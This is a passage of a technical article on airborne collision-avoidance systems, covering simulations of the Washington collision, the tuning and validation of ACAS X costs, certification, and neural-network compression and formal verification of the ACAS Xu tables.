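MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident with different equipment and inhibition heights. It ran each configuration at least 100 times, varying the surveillance errors. The simulated pilots ignored TAs and followed every RA, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one.

| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet, RAs allowed down to 300 ft | NMAC risk more than 65% lower |
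| ACAS Xa on the jet, current limits | TA about 8 seconds earlier, but no RA |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, RAs allowed down to 300 ft | NMAC risk more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS II with current limits on the jet | NMAC risk more than 50% lower |

Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would not by itself have produced a resolution advisory (RA), while lowering the altitude limit for RAs on TCAS would have removed most of the risk. The new logic helps mainly when RAs are enabled.

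These percentages come from a single encounter, which the investigators chose because it ended in a collision. They can't show how often the same settings would interrupt safe landings, or whether a climb would bring the jet into conflict with other traffic. They are also based on the assumption that every pilot complies, and they measure NMACs instead of collisions.

The height chosen for a new limit matters. Rorie and Sadler's storyboards used a proposed limit of 500 ft on approach, which would probably have suppressed an RA in this accident too. Flight 5342 passed 500 ft about 30 seconds before the collision and received its TA at 448 ft. Even the earlier TA from ACAS Xa would have come about two seconds after the jet passed 500 ft, and an RA normally follows a TA. A limit of 300 ft would not have suppressed an RA, because the last recorded heights before the impact were all above 300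 ft.

### How much protection is worth how many alerts

The best argument for suppressing RAs near the runway is that aircraft there often pass close to one another on purpose. When a helicopter pilot has a jet in sight and agrees to stay clear of it, TCAS can't take the agreement into account and may issue an RA anyway. A landing jet that follows a climb advisory has to abandon its approach and fly back into busy airspace. On the evening of the collision, flight 5342 was one of five aeroplanes approaching from the south.

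Radar data show that between January 2018 and February 2025, aeroplanes and helicopters on the two routes that PAT25 used came within 1,000 ft of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 ft 348 times. Only one of these encounters ended in a collision. A system that issued an RA in every encounter within 1,000 ft would have disrupted about 4,000 flights to prevent it. Some of those disruptions would have been justified, since a pass within 500 ft leaves little margin for error, but a crew who had followed dozens of unnecessary advisories might have hesitated to follow a necessary one.

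The control tower's conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the 30 minutes before the accident, and Homendy cites research estimating that 81–87% of such alerts are unnecessary. The alert also activated 26 seconds before the collision, and the controller responded about 6 seconds later, which shows that an alert can activate in time without preventing a collision. The controller spent part of that delay talking to another helicopter's crew, so the accident doesn't prove that earlier false alerts slowed the response.

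The case against the present limits is that they apply no matter how serious the conflict is. A smaller penalty would preserve some distinction between serious and minor conflicts. If an advisory carried a penalty of 0.1 below 900 ft instead of 0.01, the system would interrupt a landing only when the advisory was predicted to reduce NMAC risk by at least ten percentage points. An advisory that removed most of the risk of a near-certain NMAC would easily meet that threshold. But the penalty can separate dangerous encounters from routine ones only if the model predicts different risks for them. Two aircraft relying on visual separation may look just like two aircraft on a collision course until one of them turns, and by then little time is left. ACAS Xa may do better than TCAS here, since FAA studies found that it alerts 65% less often overall, but that figure doesn't establish how it would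 behave at 400 ft.

All 12 pilots in Rorie and Sadler's study wanted the RA limits changed, provided unnecessary alerts did not increase much. Of the 11 who suggested a limit for approaches, seven chose 500 ft and one chose 800 ft, but neither limit would have helped flight 5342. The other three chose 300 ft or the ground. Most pilots wanted to leave enough height and time to manoeuvre, and they thought advisories below 200 ft on approach would make a go-around much harder.

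The pilots' support is weak evidence that a lower limit would be safe. The researchers presented the exercise as a response to the Washington accident and did not show the pilots any unnecessary alerts, the main drawback of the change. The pilots had also just seen the 500 ft figure, which may have influenced their answers.

A less disruptive option is to make TAs more informative. The NTSB simulated an alerting system that uses the position and velocity aircraft broadcast by ADS-B. It would have given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision: "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending." A false alert of this kind wouldn't make the crew abandon a landing, but under existing training they would use even a correct one only to look for the other aircraft.

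### Helicopters and small drones

Helicopters spend much of their time below 900 ft, so a system with the airliner limits would be of little use to them. The draft design of ACAS Xr, the version for rotorcraft, has a lower cut-off of 200 ft, below which it switches to a "surveillance-only" mode and can't issue alerts. In some of the Washington simulations this prevented ACAS Xr from alerting, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory expects its benefit to increase significantly if the cut-off drops to 100 ft. The helicopter was above 260 ft in its last 15 seconds, although the route's ceiling was 200 ft. If it had kept below that ceiling, ACAS Xr would have been in surveillance-only mode.

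ACAS Xr and ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, can also recommend turns. A level turn avoids the conflict between an intruder below and the ground because the aircraft loses no height, but it may still lead into an obstacle. Between two and three minutes before the collision, the helicopter's crew pointed out cranes on both sides of their path.

The horizontal table has no variable for the location of obstacles, so it gives a turn towards a crane the same cost as a turn over open water. Protection from obstacles has to come from outside the table, for example from an online cost based on a map. A height cut-off is a poor substitute because it can't distinguish a clear side from a blocked one.

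### Recommendations and their status

In January 2026 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must currently carry TCAS, and require existing ones to be retrofitted with it. It also asked the FAA to evaluate lower inhibition heights for ACAS Xa and, if they proved safe, to require retrofits that include them. For rotorcraft, it recommended requiring ACAS Xr on all those flying in the airspace around the busiest airports, once RTCA, which writes the technical standards, has published a standard for ACAS Xr.

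RTCA (2025) had already added to its work plan a report on lowering the ACAS X limits while keeping unnecessary alerts at an acceptable rate, due in June 2026. According to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026), no ACAS Xa system was in service in June 2026, and existing rules require it only on entirely new aircraft types. A product manager at ACSS, which makes TCAS equipment, expected airliners to start using it between 2035 and 2040 unless Congress intervened. The company hoped to certify ACAS Xr around 2029.

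Two bills could speed this up, the Senate's ROTOR Act and the House's ALERT Act, but Congress was still trying to reconcile them in June 2026. The ALERT Act would require the FAA to set deadlines for fitting ACAS Xr to selected rotorcraft, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The FAA had already removed the stretch of helicopter route beneath the approach to runway 33 in March 2025, six weeks after the accident.

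## How the ACAS X costs were tuned, tested and approved

The first ACAS X costs for near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and advisories were rough guesses. Dynamic programming finds the best table for a given set of costs, so badly chosen costs can produce a table that pilots would reject. The developers therefore judged each table by its results in simulated encounters and changed the costs when those results were unsatisfactory.

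### Nine rounds of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months of tuning the ACAS X costs. In each of nine rounds, the team computed a table, ran it and TCAS through the same simulated encounters, listed where ACAS X fell short, and changed the costs that seemed responsible. If no existing cost captured a problem, they could add a new one. They required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure.

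The main safety measure was the risk ratio. The team also measured disruption by how often the system alerted in encounters that were not dangerous and how far its advice departed from what the aircraft was already doing. They also counted advisories that pilots tend to distrust, such as reversals and crossings. A crossing advisory tells the pilot to climb or descend through the intruder's altitude.

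The safety figures came from millions of encounters generated by a model of US radar data. For the other measures, the team replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that a TCAS monitoring programme had recorded in 21 busy terminal areas.

ACAS X was safer than TCAS and alerted less often from the first round, but its early tables had other faults.

| Early fault, compared with TCAS | Change to the costs | Last round, compared with TCAS |
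|---|---|---|
| More climb and descend advisories in the first three rounds | Higher cost for every alert, and a new cost based on the gap between the advised and current vertical rates | 28% fewer |
| Nearly five times as many reversals | Higher cost for a reversal, and an infinite cost for any further one | 65% or 68% fewer (the paper gives both) |
| 54% more crossings | Adjustments to favour crossings only in suitable encounters | 53% fewer |

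The new cost in the first row made the advice gentler. If every first advisory has the same cost, the costs don't favor "level off" over "climb at 1,500 ft/min" when both would work. If the cost depends on how much the pilot has to change the vertical rate, the system chooses the gentler advisory unless it leaves too much risk. With the new cost, level-offs and limits on vertical speed replaced many climbs and descents.

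Because ACAS X starts with gentle advice, it has to strengthen that advice 6% more often than TCAS does. TCAS more often starts with a climb or descent and then eases it to a level-off. It did this more than 9,200 times in the replayed encounters, compared with 14 times for ACAS X. The final table didn't beat TCAS on every measure, but most pilots would probably accept this trade-off.

In the worst case of reversals, an early table reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. A finite cost discourages repeated reversals but can't rule them out. At 0.01 per reversal, the cost in the research versions, ten reversals cost only a tenth as much as one NMAC. The infinite cost makes a second reversal impossible. Unlike an infinite cost for NMACs, it still lets the system rank its actions, because the system can always avoid a reversal by choosing a different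 action.

The paper's abstract and summary table give ACAS X a 59% lower alert rate than TCAS, while the main text gives 50%. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because the summary table also lists reductions of 62% for major airlines, 64% for regional airlines and 52% for business jets, all of which are above 50%. Either figure may overstate the reduction, however. The recordings came from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories, so they probably leave out encounters in which only ACAS X would have alerted.

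Team members also examined hundreds of encounters individually. When they found behaviour they disliked, they described it in general terms and had a computer count how often it occurred across the whole set. By the ninth round, the costs had become settings for controlling the system's behaviour, much like the penalties in FastMDP.

### Induced and unresolved NMACs

An unresolved NMAC happens with or without the system, while an induced NMAC happens only because of the system's advice. Holland and colleagues report both as percentages of the NMACs that would occur with no system, so the two percentages add up to the risk ratio.

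| System | Induced | Unresolved | Total risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 1.62% | 1.90% | 3.60% |
| ACAS X, ninth round | 0.81% | 0.67% | 1.48% |

The TCAS figures don't sum to the total given. The 1.90% is probably a misprint for 1.98%, which would match both the total and the 66% improvement the paper reports for unresolved NMACs.

For every 1,000 NMACs that would occur without a system, ACAS X fails to prevent about 7 (unresolved NMACs) and creates about 8 new ones (induced NMACs). Holland and colleagues note that analysts usually give induced NMACs more attention. One reason is that an unresolved NMAC leaves the people on board no worse off than they would have been without the system, whereas an induced one endangers people who would have been safe if the pilot had ignored the advice. An induced NMAC is also more likely to reveal a correctable fault, since some unresolved ones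 may have had no solution.

The cost function assigns a cost of 1 to any NMAC, whether or not the aircraft would have passed safely without advice. A change that prevented ten NMACs but caused nine new ones would therefore improve the score, so the developers had to count induced NMACs separately.

These results describe a prototype. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) covers a later version and different encounters. It gives risk ratios of 3.7–4.2% for ACAS Xa and about 4.9% for TCAS, an improvement over TCAS of 16–24%, compared with 59% in 2013. The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether the logic became less safe, but the 2013 figure is a poor estimate of the present system's improvement.

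### A better score with more near misses

von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, found a direct conflict between the optimised score and safety. They rebuilt the early head-on version of the logic and kept its costs, but computed new tables on finer grids. They expected finer grids to reduce NMACs. The new tables did achieve better scores, but they had a significantly higher probability of an NMAC. They gained more from issuing fewer alerts than they lost from the extra NMACs.

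A likely reason is how the grid represents the danger zone. Their model appears to count a pass at exactly 100 ft as an NMAC. With grid points 100 ft apart, interpolation then gives a pass at 150 ft, which is not an NMAC, a cost of 0.5. With points 50 ft apart, the same pass has a cost of 0. The coarse table therefore overestimates the danger and alerts more readily. (If a pass at exactly 100 ft did not count, a coarse grid would underestimate the danger.) In either case, changing the grid changes the balance between safety and alerts, even if the costs stay the same.

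They chose target outcomes first and then searched for costs that achieve them. Each set of costs produces a table with its own NMAC probability, alert rate, reversal rate and so on. The search keeps track of the best trade-offs it has found and tries new costs where there is most room for improvement. It needed just over 100 tables to find one that met the targets. With finer height grids, tuning the costs this way reduced the NMAC probability by roughly 15% while matching the original table on the other measures. But one of the new tables issued slightly more alerts than the original when both were tested on a still finer grid, so they advise comparing tables in simulation before choosing one.

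They also used model checking, which calculates the probability of an event from every state in a model instead of sampling encounters. They found sequences in which the system issues an advisory, cancels it and issues another. In one example, the pilot receives a climb advisory for two seconds, no advisory for one second, and then a descend advisory.

The costs may encourage the system to cancel a climb advisory and then issue a descend advisory, rather than reverse directly. In the head-on version, a direct reversal costs 0.01. Cancelling the climb gives a reward of 0.0001 and a new descend advisory costs 0.01, for a total of 0.0099. In the version with horizontal motion, a first advisory costs only 0.001, so the same sequence costs 0.0009, less than a tenth of the cost of a reversal. Raising the cost of reversals strengthens this incentive unless the designers also penalise a new alert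 soon after a cancellation. EUROCONTROL's later tests count these split sequences as a separate measure.

Model checking also showed how much the result depends on the pilot's response. From the worst starting state, the probability of an NMAC was about 7 in 10,000. If the pilot always responded immediately, the highest probability was about 2 in 100 million. These figures are exact for the model, but the model only approximates the encounter. When the researchers refined the grid used for checking, the average NMAC probability for the original table fell from 4.9 to 2.9 in 10,000, even though the table had not changed.

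### Comparing the table with a proof

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked a table from the ACAS X development programme. They worked out mathematically where each advisory is safe, confirmed the result with a theorem prover, and compared it with the table's advisory at every grid point.

The idea is simplest for a climb advisory when the intruder is flying level and the pilot responds immediately. Let $v_0$ be the ownship's vertical rate at the start, $v_f$ the advised rate and $a$ the vertical acceleration. The ownship's change in height after $t$ seconds is at least

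$$z(t) = \begin{cases} v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2 & \text{if } t < (v_f - v_0)/a \\[4pt] v_f t - \dfrac{(v_f - v_0)^2}{2a} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

for a climb that raises the vertical rate. If the intruder starts at height $h$ relative to the ownship, the advisory is safe when $h < z(t) - 100$ ft at every moment when the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally. The set of positions that meet this condition is the safe region.

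Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude, and the ownship receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. In the model, it accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 ft/s². The ownship needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 ft, so the advisory is provably safe if the aircraft stay horizontally separated for longer than that.

A delay in the pilot's response makes the condition much stricter. To cover the worst case, the proof allows the aircraft to accelerate downwards at up to a third of gravity until the pilot responds. With a three-second delay, the ownship could be descending at 32 ft/s when the pilot begins to comply, and the time it needs rises to about 17 seconds.

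The comparison covered 648.6 billion states.

| Result | Pilot responds immediately | Three-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Table's advisory is provably safe, or no advisory is | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| Another advisory would be provably safe, but the table's isn't | 2.4% | 2.3% |

The second row represents more than 15 billion states. In one of them, an intruder is 1,200 ft above the ownship and descending at 3,000 ft/min while the ownship climbs at the same rate. Without an advisory, the aircraft would cross altitudes well before meeting. The table's advisory, "do not climb", makes the ownship level off into the intruder's path, and they pass with 67 ft of vertical separation. This happened largely because the system inaccurately estimated when the aircraft would meet, a problem the ACAS X team began to correct.

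The 97.7% includes states in which no advisory is provably safe, and it gives states that almost never occur the same weight as common ones, so it isn't a safety rate. The proof also assumes that the pilot follows a single advisory indefinitely. It therefore rejects many advisories that ACAS X would strengthen or reverse in time, so the 2.3% isn't a failure rate.

The comparison can also miss faults because it assumes that both aircraft fly straight and that the intruder never changes its vertical rate. It leaves out online costs, such as those for ground proximity. It also checks only the grid points, although interpolation between them can select an advisory that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points.

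Jeannin and colleagues suggest using the safe regions in ACAS X, for instance by replacing an unsafe advisory or adding a high online cost to it. As long as the assumptions hold, this would give the system a guarantee that its optimised score can't provide. It would probably bring back many early alerts that the tuning removed, because the proof doesn't account for the option of waiting and correcting the advice later.

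### Measuring a rare event

A Monte Carlo test simulates many random encounters and counts the NMACs. If it counts $N$ NMACs, the typical error in the estimated rate is roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ of that rate. von Essen and Giannakopoulou ran 38.8 million simulations and estimated one probability at between 2.48 and 2.58 in 10,000. That is about 9,800 NMACs, with a 95% margin of error of 2%. A system ten times safer would need ten times as many runs for the same relative precision.

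Importance sampling reduces the work by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur. Each result then receives a weight to correct for this:

$$\hat{P}(\text{NMAC}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, I(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the real probability of encounter $x_i$, $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the test selects it, and $I(x_i)$ is 1 if it ends in an NMAC and 0 otherwise. If a test selects a type of encounter 50 times as often as it really occurs, each NMAC of that type counts as one fiftieth of an NMAC.

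EUROCONTROL used the same principle. It generated only encounters in which the aircraft pass within 500 ft horizontally, so any of them could become an NMAC if the vertical separation was too small. This works because ACAS Xa's advisories are vertical and hardly affect the horizontal miss distance. EUROCONTROL also devoted 6.6 million of its 9 million safety encounters to pairs of equipped aircraft between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, where it wanted more precise results, and scaled the NMAC counts down afterwards. The whole study, which varied the equipment and pilot behaviour, required about 140 million simulations and three months of computing.

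The weights are reliable only if the estimate of how often each type of encounter occurs is accurate. EUROCONTROL describes its test as equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours, but the radar data covered just over 12 million flight hours, and only 22,876 recorded encounters contributed to the safety model. The model can combine features of these encounters in new ways, but it may leave out a type of encounter that happens once in a billion hours. According to EUROCONTROL, the previous European model did not adequately represent encounters like the one over Überlingen.

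Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of waiting for them to occur. A search algorithm controls everything that the simulator would normally choose at random, such as the intruder's accelerations, the sensor errors and the pilot's delay. It looks for the sequence of events $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that ends in an NMAC and has the largest value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t)$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of each event given those before it. This is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the search favours the most likely failure. An NMAC that requires only a slow pilot would rank above one that requires a series of extreme manoeuvres by the intruder. Researchers have applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X.

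The method gives developers specific encounters to study, but it doesn't estimate how often NMACs occur. A search that finds no failure may have missed one. The method's ranking also depends on the same assumed probabilities as a Monte Carlo test, so an inaccurate model of pilot behavior may cause it to rank a failure as too unlikely to matter.

### The European tests

The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the body responsible for Europe's air traffic management research, set thresholds for ACAS Xa on many measures. EUROCONTROL used them to compare a later version of ACAS Xa with TCAS. The most important are below.

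| Measure | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio when pilots follow advisories | At least 5% lower than TCAS | 16–24% lower |
| Risk ratio when one of two equipped pilots ignores them | At least 5% lower than TCAS | About 47% lower |
| Number of resolution advisories | At least 5% lower than TCAS | About 60% lower |
| Very close encounters that trigger a corrective advisory | At least 95% | 85%, compared with 97% for TCAS |

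The reduction in alerts is the best-supported benefit. It is close to the 2013 figure, and the European radar sample avoids the gap in the US recordings because it included encounters in which either system alerted. The safety benefit when pilots comply is smaller, and it reaches the upper end of its range only if intruders broadcast their position by ADS-B.

ACAS Xa missed the last threshold, which SESAR had classed among its possible "showstoppers". ACAS Xa issued no corrective advisory in 13 of 86 very close encounters in the radar data, compared with 2 for TCAS. In these encounters, the aircraft were approaching each other very slowly. The working groups responsible for the standard accepted the result in exchange for fewer alerts and a lower collision risk. EUROCONTROL found no substantial effect on safety, but recommended telling pilots that some very close encounters won't produce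 an advisory.

This is a reasonable decision, but it means the threshold served as guidance, not as a hard constraint. SESAR had written its criteria to guide development, and EUROCONTROL used them the same way when deciding whether to recommend the finished system.

The breakdown by altitude revealed another weakness that a single total would have hidden. Between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, ACAS Xa had more NMACs than TCAS when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system, and the difference was too large to be chance. Most of the increase came from induced NMACs. In several of the worst cases, both aircraft were climbing or descending together and ACAS Xa gave one a level-off advisory that took it through the other's altitude. The risk was still very low, with a risk ratio below 0.2% for equipped pairs across all altitudes, and EUROCONTROL judged that benefits elsewhere outweighed it.

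For encounters with several intruders, EUROCONTROL relied on earlier tests done for the standard, in which ACAS Xa performed better than TCAS. It didn't simulate these encounters itself because Europe has recorded too few to build a reliable model.

### When the test resembles the tuning

The costs of ACAS X, like the settings of FastMDP, may suit only the kind of simulator in which developers tuned them. Validation studies usually simulate each encounter once and add a random altitude error to the final vertical separation, a simplification that Stroeve examined in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*. In reality, the error is present throughout the encounter and can change the advisory.

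In one simulated encounter, only one pilot follows the advisories. Without sensor errors, ACAS Xa first advises a descent, then reverses to a climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart. With errors, it may instead advise a faster descent and cause a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Simulating the encounter without errors and then adding a small error to the 1,376 ft separation would not reveal this risk.

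Stroeve estimated NMAC probabilities both ways. Including altitude errors throughout the simulation gave the same or a higher estimate in every set of encounters.

| Encounters | Increase for TCAS | Increase for ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical rate | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that the developers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to tests that used the simplification. The evidence isn't conclusive. ACAS Xa starts from a much lower risk than TCAS in encounters with horizontal turns, so the 63% increase applies to a small number. All the encounters also involved two equipped aircraft at about 12,000 ft, in the altitude band where EUROCONTROL found ACAS Xa weaker, so the gap might be smaller at other altitudes.

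Pilot behaviour had a much larger effect than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. A late response can be worse than none. In one ACAS Xa encounter, the aircraft passed 659 ft apart when both pilots responded normally and 450 ft apart when one did nothing. When that pilot responded slowly, the two aircraft manoeuvred towards each other and had an NMAC.

Stroeve argues that approval tests should differ from those used in design, and should vary the pilots and sensors as well as the encounters. EUROCONTROL's study partly meets this standard. It used a new encounter model and included pilots who ignored advisories, but every pilot who responded had the same fixed delay, and the study added altitude errors after the simulation.

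### Flight tests and certification

Flight tests show whether the equipment works in a real aircraft. The FAA scheduled a proof-of-concept test of ACAS X for August 2013, with twelve encounter scenarios to validate the simulations and the hardware. Another test, planned for 2015, was to include new tracking software. A few dozen flights can expose a faulty sensor or a confusing display, but they are too few to measure a risk ratio of 1.48%, because even a system that failed several times as often would probably pass every flight.

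EUROCONTROL says developers validated the ACAS Xa tracking software with only tens of thousands of flight hours, but the advisory logic with simulations equivalent to billions of hours. It notes that validation missed two recent faults in TCAS equipment, which took more than a year to find and correct, and therefore recommends monitoring ACAS Xa throughout its service life.

RTCA and EUROCAE jointly develop the technical standard for ACAS Xa. RTCA publishes the US version, now DO-385A, and EUROCAE publishes the European equivalent, ED-256A, dated June 2023. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality Change 1* (2019) corrected problems that emerged when manufacturers first implemented the original standard. ACAS Xo is an additional mode for operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. The FAA's Technical Standard Order TSO-C219, dated 28 February 2020, sets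 the minimum performance that ACAS Xa/Xo equipment must meet for approval.

The standard specifies the algorithms and supplies the finished tables, about 80 MB of data, but Stroeve notes that it leaves out the decision model and the reward function that produced them. A manufacturer has to show that its equipment behaves as the standard requires, but doesn't need to know how heavily the reward function penalized an alert relative to an NMAC. Regulators rely on separately measured outcomes, such as NMACs, alerts and reversals, so a table's score under the reward function doesn't determine whether it passes.

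European Union law now accepts either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS on aircraft that may carry more than 19 passengers or weigh more than 5.7 tonnes at take-off, according to FlightGlobal. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) also lists both as compliant. The operational monitoring that EUROCONTROL recommended cannot begin until airlines start using ACAS Xa.

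## Neural network copies of the ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. According to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, it advises gentler climbs and descents than the airliner version, because many drones can't climb quickly, and compensates by also advising turns. Advice on turns requires a horizontal table, which is far larger than the vertical one.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the original horizontal table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Developers made it about 180 times smaller by dropping grid points where the scores changed smoothly, but it still took up more than 2 GB. The researchers wanted to shrink it to less than 120 MB so that it would run on older avionics. Modern computers can easily hold 2 GB, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow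 and expensive.

The reduced table covers 120 million states. Each state consists of the horizontal geometry, the speeds, the previous advisory, and $\tau$, here the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. For each state, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

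Julian and colleagues replaced the 600 million stored scores with a neural network, a formula that calculates the five scores from the state. The state passes through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the table's scores. The first network had about 600,000 adjustable numbers and took up 2.4 MB. It chose a different advisory from the table at 2% of the grid points. Decision trees, the best alternative the researchers found, differed at more than 6%, even at close to 100 MB.

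### Keeping the ranking as well as the scores

The network learns a score for each advisory, although learning only the best advisory for each state would be simpler. ACAS X needs the scores because it averages them when the sensors are uncertain, combines them when there are several intruders, and adjusts them with online costs.

Networks that learn scores are usually trained to minimise the squared error, but even a small error can change the advice because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores. A network trained this way matched the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues raised this to 90–94% with an asymmetric loss, which penalises an error more heavily if it could change the ranking.

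Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write out a later version. If $e$ is the network's score minus the table's score, and a higher score is better, the loss for one advisory is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} e^2 & \text{if the error can't change the ranking} \\ 40\,(e^2 + |e|) & \text{if a worse advisory scores too high} \\ 40\,(N-1)(e^2 + |e|) & \text{if the best advisory scores too low} \end{cases}$$

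where $N$ is the number of advisories. The factor $N-1$ compensates for there being only one best advisory in each state.

Suppose the table gives a left turn −1.0 and a right turn −1.1, so left is better.

| Network | Left | Right | Squared error | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | −1.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | −1.1 | −1.0 | 0.02 | 22 |

Both networks have the same squared error, although B would turn the aircraft the wrong way. The asymmetric loss is about a thousand times larger for B.

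Network A has a less obvious fault, which the loss barely penalises. It widens the gap between the two turns from 0.1 to 0.3. Adding an online cost of 0.2 to the left turn therefore changes the table's advisory to the right turn but leaves network A's at left. Julian and colleagues found that their networks also responded too weakly to online costs. They fixed this by applying the costs first and training the network to keep the resulting ranking. This works for costs that depend on the encounter, such as one that discourages ending a strong turn too early. It would be harder for a cost based on a terrain map, because the network's inputs don't include the aircraft's location.

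### The simulated results

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the single large network had 18% fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the table, but it took 50 times as long to run. The researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of $\tau$ and five previous advisories. Only one network runs for each state, which made the system slightly faster than the table. They then compared several versions with an updated table in 10 million encounters.

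| Version | NMACs per million encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 147 | 67% | 2.7% |
| First set of small networks | 185 | 57% | 4.8% |
| After removing a sudden jump in the scores | 156 | 61% | 4.4% |
| After also training with online costs | 145 | 65% | 3.1% |

The first set of networks had 25% more NMACs than the table, partly because a penalty applied in some states but not in neighbouring ones, which made the scores jump. Networks of this kind represent jumps poorly, and trying to fit them also reduced accuracy elsewhere. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the network's output instead.

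The difference between 147 and 145 is too small to show that the final networks are safer than the table, but they can still outperform it in individual encounters, so a disagreement with the table is not always a mistake. The table uses the scores of the nearest grid point, while a network's scores vary smoothly between points. In one simulated encounter, this made the network alert seven seconds earlier and avoid an NMAC.

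Simulations cover only a sample of encounters, so researchers have also looked for guarantees. These address different questions:

- Does the network choose the same advisory as the table?
- Does it give the intended advisory throughout a region of states?
- Does the aircraft stay out of an NMAC if it follows the network's advice second after second?

A network can pass one of these checks and fail another.

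### Matching the table exactly

A designer can guarantee a match with the table at every grid point by storing the exceptions. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, run a network on every grid point and save the table's advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the state isn't there. Even a poor network would match the table this way, but its list would be longer.

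Researchers at the German Aerospace Center tested the method on two simplified open-source systems, HCAS, which gives horizontal advice, and VCAS, which gives vertical advice. The best network designs were correct for at least 97% of the data. Together, the network and its exceptions were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS. The savings may not carry over to the full ACAS X systems, whose state spaces are up to 10,000 times larger than those of HCAS and VCAS.

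The guarantee covers only the grid points. Between them, the network could give an advisory that the table doesn't give at any of the surrounding points. An earlier version of the method checked whole boxes of states instead, but only for $\tau = 0$ and one fixed speed for each aircraft.

The best results also came from networks trained to pick the table's top advisory without learning its scores. Christensen and colleagues note that leaving out the scores doesn't change the advice at the grid points. That is true for one intruder in a precisely known state, but other cases need the scores, so Julian and colleagues kept them.

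### Proving an advisory over a region

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked properties of the 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks with a solver that covers every state in a region, including those between grid points. One property is that if the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The region is a box of inputs, in feet, radians and feet per second:

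$$1{,}500 \le \rho \le 1{,}800, \quad |\theta| \le 0.06, \quad \psi \ge 3.10, \quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980, \quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance, $\theta$ the bearing, $\psi$ the relative heading, and $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ the two speeds. In these networks a lower score is better, so the property is

$$\min_{a \neq \text{COC}} f_a(x) < f_{\text{COC}}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the box}$$

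where $f_a(x)$ is the network's score for advisory $a$ and COC stands for "clear of conflict". The solver searches for a state that violates the inequality. If it proves that there isn't one, the property holds.

The search is difficult because each unit has two modes. A unit is active if its weighted sum is positive, and then passes the sum on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once every unit's mode is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, which standard methods can solve. But each network has 300 units, so there are up to $2^{300}$ combinations of modes to try.

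A tiny network shows how splitting helps. Let the input $x$ be between −1 and 1, and let the output be

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can output at most 1, so a simple bound gives $y \le 2$, which isn't enough. The solver therefore splits on the first unit:

- If the unit is active, $x$ is at least 0. The second unit must then output zero, so $y = x \le 1$.
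- If the unit is inactive, $x$ is at most 0. The second unit then outputs $-x$, so $y = -x \le 1$.

The property holds in both cases, and the solver never had to split on the second unit. Reluplex postpones splitting by letting a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and then trying to repair them. It splits only after five repairs to the same unit. Katz, Barrett and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, they could resolve the rest without splitting.

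| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
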